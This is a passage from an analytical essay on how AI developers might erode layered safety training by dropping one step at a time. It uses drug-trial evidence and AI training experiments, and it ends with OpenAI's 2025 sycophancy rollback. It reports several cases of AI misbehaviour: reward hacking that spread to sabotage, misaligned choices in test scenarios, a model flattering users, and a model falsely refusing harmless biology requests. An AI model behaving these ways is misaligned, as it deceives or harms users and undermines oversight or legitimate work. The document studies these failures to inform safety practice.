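If researchers regularly accepted slightly worse treatments, the combined results of many trials should favour the old ones. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) combined 175 comparisons from 170 published trials and found almost no difference. The relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome on the new treatment divided by the risk on the old one, was 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.978 to 1.010). For the 130 comparisons that met the standard for non-inferiority without showing superiority, it was 0.995. The median margin would have allowed a relative risk of 1.31, so on average the new treatments lost none of the efficacy that researchers were prepared to give up.

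Journals may be less likely to publish trials in which the new treatment did badly, and Soonawala and colleagues warn that this could have skewed their result. Beryl and Vach reduced this problem in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (2011) by starting from a public register of trials. They obtained results for 63 of 74 completed trials, and the average effect favoured the new treatments. They concluded that a decline in standard treatments was "not imminent, at least on average", but still saw a risk that individual treatments with worse effects would be approved.

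In a later paper from the same research group, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to calculate how likely it was that a treatment accepted under those conditions was truly worse than the old one. The median was 56%, assuming that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse to begin with. If only half are worse, the average chance falls to 36%, and Gladstone and Vach acknowledge that the evidence on average effects may fit this assumption better. Their result is mainly a warning about what the margins would let through if researchers started testing weaker treatments.

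### Trials that cut back an existing treatment

Most of these trials compared different treatments, and a new drug can be better than an old one. A smaller dose or shorter course of the same drug is less likely to treat the disease better than the original. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2018), in *Do non-inferiority trials of reduced intensity therapies show reduced effects?*, examined this kind of trial separately. They collected 182 comparisons from five years of non-inferiority trials in five leading medical journals. In 36 of these comparisons, the new treatment was a less intensive version of the existing one.

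| Result | Same treatment at reduced intensity | Other new treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Non-inferior or superior | 58.3% | 82.2% |
| Superior | 2.8% | 18.5% |
| Estimate favoured the existing treatment | 77.8% | 39.7% |
| Average difference in risk (positive means the new treatment did worse) | +2.5 points | −0.7 points |

This is probably the most relevant medical evidence for a developer that wants to cut safety steps. The average difference across all trials was near zero, but the reduced treatments usually did somewhat worse than the originals. More than half of them still passed, and Aberegg and colleagues suggest that many of these passes may be errors and that bio-creep may be occurring.

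This evidence for bio-creep is indirect, however. Each comparison covers a single reduction, so the figures help estimate the loss from one step but not the total loss after several. The average loss of 2.5 points also includes treatments that failed the test, and those that passed may have lost less. About four in ten reductions did not pass, so in many cases the trials worked as intended. A small loss may also be worth accepting if the lighter treatment spares patients serious side effects.

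*The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a chain of reductions in which researchers would test a shorter course of treatment, accept it, and then use it as the control for a still shorter one. It proposes testing all the durations in the same trial instead, which avoids the moving baseline.

### Applying the results to AI

None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to safety training is reasoning by analogy. They suggest that testing each new version against the last is often harmless when new versions are as likely to be better as worse. The risk is greater when each version is a cheaper copy of the last, and greater still when conditions change between tests.

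A developer can check for a moving baseline more easily than a doctor can. If it keeps the original model, it can run the original and the latest version on the same test. It can also switch off the outer safeguards for a test, as OpenAI and Google do, and use the bare model as the equivalent of a placebo group. A doctor usually can't withhold an effective treatment for this purpose. Testing a model without refusal training may take an extra training run, which a developer under cost pressure may skip.

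Without that comparison, a series of passes can show very little. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that a non-inferiority trial needs a well-established standard, because showing that two unproven therapies are alike would typically do little to advance knowledge. Similarly, if a developer never measured how much harm its original recipe prevented, showing that the new recipe performs like the old one doesn't establish how much harm either prevents.

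The constancy assumption looks harder to satisfy in AI than in medicine. A drug stays chemically the same while the patients change, but a developer changes the model with each release, and users and attackers change how they use it. Refusal training that worked well on a chatbot may work less well on a model that can carry out long tasks with tools. A developer that relies on last year's measurement of refusal training's effect is in the position of the simulated researchers whose drugs were helping fewer and fewer patients. Adding more of last year's test requests would make the comparison between two versions more precise but would not reveal the change in that effect.

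Researchers also fix a trial's margin before they see the results, and drug regulators publish guidance on how to choose it. A developer may have no such margin, so its managers could compare a drop in safety with the money saved and decide afterwards that the drop was small enough. Even in medicine, margins vary with the stakes. Gladstone and Vach put the median chance that an accepted treatment was worse at 41% in trials that measured deaths, compared with 58% in the others. A developer might likewise be more careful with its most dangerous hazards and let protection against lesser ones erode.

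Drug trials are least informative about redundancy. A weaker drug usually produces worse results in the patients who take it, but weakening a safety step may have no visible effect while other steps catch what it misses. Mo and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. Where malaria is endemic, adults commonly recover without treatment, so an ineffective medicine can produce excellent results in a trial of adults and still fail often in children.

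## What training experiments show about overlapping safety steps

Researchers have compared language models trained with and without particular safety steps, which gives more direct evidence than an analogy with drug trials. The clearest example is *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which used models with 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by commercial standards. The standard version learned from ordinary web text. For the safety-pretrained version, the researchers rewrote harmful passages to explain the harm, and added examples of refusals and articles with moral lessons.

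The researchers measured each model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which it complies, at three points. Straight after pretraining, the rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Both then went through ordinary safety tuning, which taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and all the models' rates fell to near zero. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, while the safety-pretrained model's rose only slightly.

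A developer that compared the two models after safety tuning would have been testing the removal of the pretraining step alone, with refusal training still in place. It would have seen almost no benefit from the step, which required generating 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, so the step would have been an obvious candidate for cutting. The benefit appeared only when the mathematics training weakened the refusal training, which fits the hypothesis. Such a change is ordinary, because companies routinely fine-tune models for their own work without meaning to affect safety.

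"Near zero" is a loose description, however. The standard model's rate was 38.8% after the mathematics training, so if it nearly quadrupled, it started at about 10%. The tuned models may therefore have differed by several points before that training, and a careful test might have detected the difference.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each passage of the pretraining text, and did the same during fine-tuning. They compared the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model with a conventionally trained one and with the model that Maini and colleagues had released. All three complied with almost no direct harmful requests. When the researchers manipulated the prompts, their own model complied least often. That model was trained with verdicts in both stages, so the comparison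 doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

### Adding the safety steps one at a time

Maini and colleagues also built up their pretraining data in stages. The table shows the attack success rate of each resulting model after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
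| Rephrased harmful text added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Moral education lowered the rate by less than the refusals did, although it produced the lowest rate and Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain. The credit each step receives also depends on the order in which the steps are added, a problem the Shapley value addresses. The researchers made the moral education articles by rewriting the refusal dialogues, so the two probably teach some of the same things. If the researchers had added the articles first, the articles might have received some of the credit that went to the refusals.

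The researchers lowered the rate further, to about 8%, by scattering a warning tag through unsafe passages during pretraining, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harmful content. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, on a model with standard pretraining, the rate was about 30%. That model also lacked the other pretraining steps, which may explain part of the gap.

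The most surprising result is the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% when the model learned only from the safest text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to unsafe material if it has never seen any. On these figures, a developer whose only pretraining safeguard was this filter would have made its model safer by dropping it, so a company is sometimes right to remove a safety step. But none of the models in the table combined raw web text with the rephrased passages and refusals, so the results don't show whether the filter would still make a model less safe when used with the other steps.

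In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) retested two of these models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model held up only slightly better than the unfiltered one when they trained it further on harmful answers, and it was much more vulnerable to one kind of manipulated prompt. They propose that filtering can remove precise knowledge, such as facts from a small set of scientific documents, but is a poor way to remove a general tendency, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests.

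Their own experiments support the claim about knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. On multiple-choice questions about the subject, where guessing would score 25%, one filtered model scored 33.9% and the unfiltered model scored 43.6%. General knowledge scores fell by only about one point, and the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

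A model can still learn filtered knowledge if it can infer it from the data that remains. Li and colleagues showed this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, using a model of only 135 million parameters. They removed every statement explaining how to cause a harmful outcome but kept descriptions of side effects. The model learned to work backwards from the side effects to the removed information. After tuning, it refused direct harmful requests, but it complied with 30.6% of harmful requests when the researchers manipulated the start of its answer, and with 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning.

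Removing the side effects as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. A developer could easily decide that the stricter filter wasn't worth the loss of accuracy, especially one that tested only direct requests, which the models refused under either filter.

### Safeguards that fail under different conditions

O'Brien and colleagues also combined their data filter with a later safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled when it processes harmful material. On ordinary questions about dangerous biology, the two safeguards performed about equally well, so either could have seemed like a substitute for the other.

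Data filtering and circuit breaking failed under different conditions. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not teach the filtered models what the filter had removed. Filtering failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, because a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. Circuit breaking made models much less able to use such a passage.

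Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best across all the tests, but on several individual tests they did no better than models with filtering alone. A test that removed only circuit breaking would therefore have shown its benefit only if it included conditions that defeat filtering. The overlap is narrower than in the earlier worked example because the two safeguards are redundant only on ordinary questions. Under conditions that defeat one, the other is the only safeguard left.

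Every model failed when the researchers both trained it further on the dangerous subject and supplied the relevant passage. This is probably because the training undid circuit breaking and the passage supplied the knowledge that the filter had removed. A developer that tried the two challenges separately could have seen a model with both safeguards withstand each one and concluded that it was well protected.

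O'Brien and colleagues added another layer by training the model on false documents about biological threats. They expected this to strengthen the filter, but it produced no convincing improvement and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that the documents made the models better at guessing answers from superficial clues. Like the filter that kept only the safest text, this was a plausible safety step that a developer might have been right to remove.

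Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes several remedies for one failure. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

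Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last remedy kept the model from extending its cheating into worse behaviour. Because all three worked against the same failure, a developer that used them together might see little change after removing any one. This is inferred from the results and would need its own test.

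The study also found that standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer that kept this training and tested only in chat could therefore drop all three remedies without seeing anything wrong.

### Do the effects add or overlap?

Researchers can test every combination of two safety steps by training four models. *Alignment Pretraining* reports such a comparison, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. One step filtered out most text about AI, including fictional and factual accounts of AI systems behaving badly. The other added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well.

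Each test scenario offered two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users would want. For example, a model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the results when the prompt also described the model as "helpful, honest, and harmless".

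| Pretraining data | Before later training | After later training | After later training, with the added description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filter only | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good-behaviour documents only | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Both steps | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3% |

Before the later training, the filter lowered the misalignment rate by 13.8 points on its own, but by only 5 points when the model also had the good-behaviour documents. The documents had already cut the rate to 9.2%, which left the filter much less to prevent. If each step reduced the rate by the same proportion with or without the other, the model with both would have scored 6.4%. It scored 4.2%, so each step's proportional effect was at least as large in combination. Measured in points, though, the filter's contribution looks small in the full recipe, which can make the two steps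 seem to duplicate each other.

The filter made even less difference after the later training, which taught the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With the good-behaviour documents, filtering lowered the rate by 2 points under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" description. Without that description, the filtered model's rate was 2.4 points higher than the unfiltered model's, a difference small enough that the wording of the prompts could explain it.

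*Alignment Pretraining* concludes that filtering is unnecessary in this setting, because the small gain doesn't justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text. The manager in the opening example made a similar decision, but the researchers were better informed because they had also measured what the filter did by itself. They add that filtering may remain important for some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

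*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports a similar four-way comparison for a model that handles images and text, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the two safety steps. With neither step, 43.9% of the model's answers were safe, averaged over three kinds of attack. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 90.2%, and reinforcement learning alone to 81.6%. With both, almost all of the model's answers were safe.

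Fine-tuning alone gains 46.3 points and reinforcement learning alone gains 37.7. These add up to 84 points, although there were only 56.1 to gain, so the two stages overlap substantially. Removing reinforcement learning from the full recipe would lose about 10 points and removing fine-tuning about 18, but removing both would lose about 56. The paper calls both stages indispensable, which is true only if the developer needs nearly perfect results.

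The results also varied by attack, which the averages don't show. Against one of the three attacks, the model gave safe answers 97.0% of the time with both stages, 90.5% with fine-tuning alone and 59.5% with reinforcement learning alone. A developer that dropped fine-tuning based on the average would lower the rate of safe answers against that attack by 37.5 percentage points.

*Alignment Pretraining* also provides some evidence that hidden losses don't occur everywhere. After the safety tuning, the researchers trained their models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. Misalignment rates changed little, whatever the pretraining data. Harmless fine-tuning therefore does not always cause the delayed failure seen in *Safety Pretraining*. One possible reason for the difference is that the standard model in *Alignment Pretraining* already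 chose the misaligned action about a third of the time before the extra training, so there was less hidden weakness to uncover.

Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice had a much larger effect. The researchers used bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, and every model became misaligned well beyond the subject of its training. The good-behaviour documents gave no consistent protection. A pretraining step that lowers everyday misbehaviour can therefore still fail from the same cause as the later safety training.

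### When one step changes what another does

A safety step can also reduce misalignment in one training recipe and increase it in another. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the later training lowered the misalignment rate from 44.7% to 34.9% in the model with neither pretraining step, but raised it from 9.2% to 13.2% in the model trained on good-behaviour documents. The researchers attribute the rise to a mismatch between the later safety examples, which dealt mainly with misuse by customers, and the documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking by AI systems. The test prompts were not identical before and after the later training, which may explain some of the change.

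Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems throughout pretraining raised the misalignment rate from 44.7% to 50.8%. After the later training, however, the model trained on these documents scored 26.9%, compared with 34.9% for the model trained without them. Early exposure may have given the model a clearer representation of the bad behaviour, which made it easier for later training to suppress. When the researchers added the documents near the end of pretraining instead, the final rate was about 45%. A developer that judged the documents' effect before the later training would have expected them to do harm in every case.

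The best time to start a safety step can also depend on other steps. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data and safety methods the same but started the methods either at the beginning of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of the text. With ordinary text generation, models were often most robust when they were trained first on only safe text and later on the rewritten harmful material. This advantage was clearest after harmless fine-tuning. But with a generation method that steers the model away from unsafe continuations, an early start made the model easier to steer.

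Testing an early start by removing only that step could therefore give opposite results for two products built from the same model if only one uses the steering method. If the company later dropped the steering to save computing power, its pretraining schedule might no longer be the right one.

### Compensation inside a network

Similar effects occur inside a single trained network, which processes text through a series of layers. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 study named after the monster that regrows its heads, found that when researchers disable one layer, later layers can partly make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains the problem with a small model:

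y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is the output of the part under test, f is the contribution of a later part, and y is the final result. Normally x equals u. Suppose f is zero when the part under test is working, but equals u when that part is disabled. Then y equals u in both cases, so disabling the part appears to have no effect.

Removing x can also leave y unchanged if the later part always cancels x by contributing −x, because the final result is then zero whether x is working or not. In that case x contributes nothing to the result, whereas in the case of repair it does useful work and has a backup. A test that records only the change in y can't distinguish the two cases, and single-removal tests of safety steps have the same weakness. Disabling both parts would distinguish them, because the result would fall from u to zero only in the case of repair.

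*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) later found this compensation in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continues this line of research. These results show that redundancy can arise without anyone designing it. They don't establish that safety training stages back one another up, since a layer responds while the model is running and a training stage changes the model before anyone uses it.

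### Small models and narrow tests

The main training experiments used models with 135 million to about 7 billion parameters. Larger models might depend less on any one step, or they might retain more of what they learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* cites evidence for the second possibility, but acknowledges that nobody knows how the effects of safety steps in pretraining change with scale.

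Few of these experiments can rule out chance. Training a model twice on the same data with a different random starting point, or seed, can give somewhat different results. *Alignment Pretraining* used a single seed for each model because of the cost. Its error margins cover changes in question wording but not variation between training runs. The gap between 44.7% and 9.2% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a 2-point difference between two finished models could easily be.

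The tests are also narrow. Most count refusals, and a model can refuse a harmful request because it has learned what such requests look like, without any broader disposition to avoid harm. The scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* come closer to testing motives, since they offer the model power or self-preservation. But choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task, and a model could pick the better option because it recognises which answer is expected.

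No one appears to have published an experiment that removes a frontier model's safety steps one after another and retests the model each time. Cost is part of the reason. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and cost roughly $35,000, so comparing four small models cost about $140,000. Training each version with three random seeds would triple that, and a frontier model costs far more to train. Developers could test the later stages of training more cheaply, because they can start each version from the same pretrained model.

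## What safety steps cost and when the cost favours removal

A redundant safety step becomes a candidate for removal when keeping it makes the model less capable, uses extra computing power, takes up staff and calendar time, or makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers have measured the loss of capability far more often than the other three effects.

### Lost capability

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of the alignment tax back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021), which found that mild measures did not make large models perform worse. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) reported that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard benchmarks, and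 that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage recovered much of the loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that small models lost capability in RLHF but larger ones gained.

Later research still found these losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy they tried, but a slight loss remained.

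Losses were much larger in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave three such models safety training on 1,000 examples. They tried two sets of examples. One paired each harmful question with a brief stock thought and a flat refusal, and the other, from the SafeChain dataset, contained long reasoning. The table shows the results for one model, s1.1-32B.

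| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with flat refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The flat refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they lowered the model's accuracy by more than its reasoning training had raised it. The other set lowered accuracy less but was also less effective. On LIMO, another of the three models, it reduced accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers, which stayed at about 30%.

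Xie and colleagues confirmed the tax on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning accuracy fell from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the safety data. They suspected that accuracy fell because other models had written the safety examples, so training on them pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. When they had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training on them, accuracy fell only to between 42.3% and 48.7%. Average safety scores were at most about 3 points lower than with the original examples.

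*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own answers instead of prewritten ones. As the model writes an answer, a frozen copy that has also been given a safety instruction supplies its probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model towards those probabilities. The model and the copy differ most in the first few tokens, where the model commits to complying or refusing, so training corrects those tokens most and disturbs the rest of the reasoning less. Across five models, average reasoning scores changed by between −3.7 and +2.5 points.

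Fu and colleagues also trained the same five models on SafeChain's original answers. The smallest Qwen3 model lost 12.7 points of reasoning accuracy. The largest lost none, but it gave harmful answers more often after the training than before it (34.0% against 27.3%). In a second model family, the larger model lost more accuracy than the smaller one, so these results don't establish that larger models can be made safer without losing accuracy.

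The most direct challenge to the tax comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, who say that their method effectively eliminates it. At each training step they calculate two gradients, g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

which removes the part that works against reasoning. The guarantee holds only to a first approximation, so small losses can still build up over many steps. In practice there was little loss. The average score for mathematics, coding and knowledge went from 65.5 to 64.8 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4 to 73.8 in one twice that size.

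After the safety training, however, the model refused 47.7% of harmless prompts of the kind that safety-trained models tend to reject, up from 4.7%. Further training on harmless prompts lowered the rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original. Someone who looked only at the reasoning scores would see no drawback to the safety training.

Across these results, the usefulness lost to safety training depends on the method, the data and the model. A developer that has measured only one recipe may therefore blame safety training in general for a fault in that recipe. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

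### Computing, time and refused requests

Safety training can take very little computing. Each run by Huang and colleagues took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end processors. Working on pretraining data takes more. Maini and colleagues ran a safety classifier over 600 billion tokens, in addition to generating their rewritten text. They found no loss on standard benchmarks and a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, so most of the burden was the upfront computing.

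Safeguards around a finished model cost money every time someone uses it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, chiefly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Running a model with these classifiers took 23.7% more computing.

Staff and calendar time are harder to estimate, because developers seldom publish them. Anthropic's trial of an earlier prototype, for example, took two months, during which 183 outside participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat the system. That figure excludes the time of Anthropic's own staff, and there is no comparable figure for a release without the trial. *Alignment Pretraining* counts the difficulty of implementation as part of the safety tax, alongside lost capability.

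The cost in refused requests can look tiny on average. With the 2025 classifiers, Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic than without them, a difference too small to separate from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But the refusals may fall heavily on a few users. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports what happened when AI models had to screen biological sequences for hazards:

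| Model | Refused to engage with toxins | Refused to engage with harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

A biologist using Sonnet 5 for this work would have good reason to complain about its false refusals, even if they barely affected the company's overall figures. Many of them were avoidable, since Opus 4.8 refused requests about nearly as many toxins with less than a fifth as many false refusals. Haiku 4.5 had no false refusals, but it didn't refuse requests about any of the toxins either.

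### How a small cost can outweigh a hidden benefit

A manager who weighs costs against single-removal tests is applying a simple rule, which is to drop a step if

c > V · (h₋ − h)

Cost favours removing a step when c > V(h₋ − h), where c is the cost of the step, h is the harm rate in percentage points with every step in place, h₋ is the harm rate with only this step removed, and V is what the company would pay to avoid one percentage point of harm. If the steps are fully redundant, h₋ equals h and the right-hand side is zero, so any cost favours removal, however much the company cares about safety.

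Partial redundancy can have the same result. Suppose that the three safeguards in the earlier worked example each cost 2% of the training budget, and that the company would pay 1% of the budget to avoid each percentage point of harm. Removing any one safeguard raises the harm rate from 0.1% to 1%. The company would pay only 0.9% of the budget to avoid that increase, which is less than the 2% it would save, so each safeguard fails the test. If the company removes all three, it saves 6% of the budget but adds harm that it would have paid 99.9% of the budget to avoid.

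Testing the removal of one safety step at a time understates the steps' combined benefit, because most of the protection comes from steps covering for one another. Such tests can also understate the inconvenience to customers. If refusal training and a classifier both reject the same harmless request, dropping only one of them won't help the customer. Computing savings come much closer to adding up in full, since each step the company drops usually saves its own share.

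The next table adds the cost of the safety steps to the cost of the remaining harm, both as percentages of the training budget. It includes the earlier cases in which the model without safeguards misbehaves in 2% or 60% of tests.

| Steps kept | Total when every case is dangerous | Total when the bare model misbehaves in 2% of tests | Total when it misbehaves in 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 6.1% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
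| Two | 5.0% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| One | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| None | 100% | 2.0% | 60% |

When every case is dangerous, a company that retests after each removal will drop one step and keep two. On these figures, that is the right decision because the third step costs more than it is worth. A company that valued safety more than about 2.2 times as much would keep all three steps, even if it relied on single-removal tests.

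The 2% column is more troubling because the cheapest choice there is to keep no safety steps, and a careful company that retests honestly at every stage would end up making it. Keeping none saves only 0.2% of the budget compared with keeping one. If the next model misbehaves in 60% of cases and the company hasn't rebuilt its safeguards in time, the total cost is 60% of the budget, compared with 8% if it had kept one step.

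For a company that plans for that possibility, keeping one step is cheaper on average than keeping none if the company sees more than about a 0.4% chance that the more dangerous model will reach customers before it can restore its safeguards. Adding a second step lowers the average cost further only if that chance exceeds about 35%. A small risk can therefore justify keeping one step on cost grounds, but it is a much weaker argument for keeping a second. These thresholds depend on the invented prices, and a company facing catastrophic harm should set V far higher.

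### Making a step cheaper instead of dropping it

The removal rule treats the cost of a step as fixed, but engineers can often reduce it. For example, Anthropic said that the first prototype of its classifiers refused too many harmless requests and used so much computing that it "might not be practical to deploy". The 2025 version was much cheaper, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, says that version's computing overhead and refusals still made it less viable to deploy.

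A new classifier that read each answer together with its prompt gave better protection but used about 50% more computing than the earlier pair of classifiers. A smaller classifier, at about a third of the cost, was then added in front of it and passed on only the suspicious conversations, roughly a tenth of the total. On these figures, the two together cost about 43% as much as running the larger one on everything (a third plus a tenth). With newer underlying models and other improvements, the total cost fell by a factor of 5.4.

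The largest further reduction in computation came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity the model already produces while writing an answer. With a probe doing the first screening, the system needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final computing overhead of about 1% and a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless requests over a month of traffic. That rate is not strictly comparable with the earlier 0.38%, which was an increase over an unguarded model in a much smaller sample. The fall in computation is too large to be explained by such differences in measurement.

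A saving on that scale would change the worked example. If each step cost about 0.1% of the budget instead of 2%, every step would pass the single-removal test and the company would keep all three. But cheaper steps may be less independent. A probe depends on the model's own internal activity, so a change to the model could conceivably weaken both the probe and the model's trained refusals. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the external classifier caught different things, which is some reassurance about the independence of those two.

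Other steps, such as RLHF, need no such protection because they improve the product. Fu and colleagues' training method raised the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning score by 2.5 points and cut its harmful answers from 27.3% to 1.9%, although the model also refused more harmless requests. O'Brien and colleagues' filter for text about biological threats needed very little computing. Maini and colleagues published their rewritten text, so another developer could use it without paying to generate it again.

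### Where the pressure is strongest

Cost pressure is strongest on a safety step when the company sees its price every month but seldom sees its benefit. An always-on classifier is one example. The company pays for its computing, and customers complain when it blocks them by mistake. Most of its benefit is harm that didn't happen, and the company can't easily tell how much of that harm another safeguard would have prevented. Competition can increase the pressure. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar pull towards cheaper ways of working as a cost gradient.

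The way developers measure progress adds to the imbalance, because they run capability benchmarks on every version and a loss of capability shows up within days. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, advises engineers to stop reinforcement learning once the alignment tax passes an acceptable limit, typically a 2–5% drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This rule limits the loss of capability but sets no minimum level of safety. The handbook also says that lowering the drift penalty β reduces the tax but may sacrifice safety, so an engineer who looks only at the benchmark has a reason to lower β.

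The pressure to remove a step is weaker when the step improves the product, costs little, or guards against harm so serious that even a slight increase in risk outweighs the saving. An unwillingness to pay for safety, the shared failure mode Dung and Mai describe, therefore threatens some layers much more than others. Once a developer has paid for safer pretraining data, dropping it from the finished model would save nothing. Cost matters again at the next pretraining run, when the developer must decide whether to prepare new data and may have only the old model's single-removal results to go by.

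## What developers have actually dropped, weakened or restored

Developers rarely announce that they have dropped a safety step. The public record is mainly a few incident reports, some published training recipes and company policies. It includes additions and repairs as well as cuts. The best-documented case, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, began with additions.

### How OpenAI diluted a safeguard by adding to it

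OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes described earlier combined to cause this by weakening its main reward signal.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explains that these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. Other changes involved more recent data and ChatGPT's memory of its users.

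Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 10 points below an honest one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 4 points. Any one change leaves the honest answer 6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 2 points ahead, so training makes flattery more likely.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the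 model, but it had not turned any of this into a launch test.

Managers therefore had to weigh good results against a few people's unease. They launched the model because users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called wrong. The user trial was probably a weak check on this fault. It measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward signal had trained the model to give answers people liked, so the trial and the reward signal could fail for the same reason.

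OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

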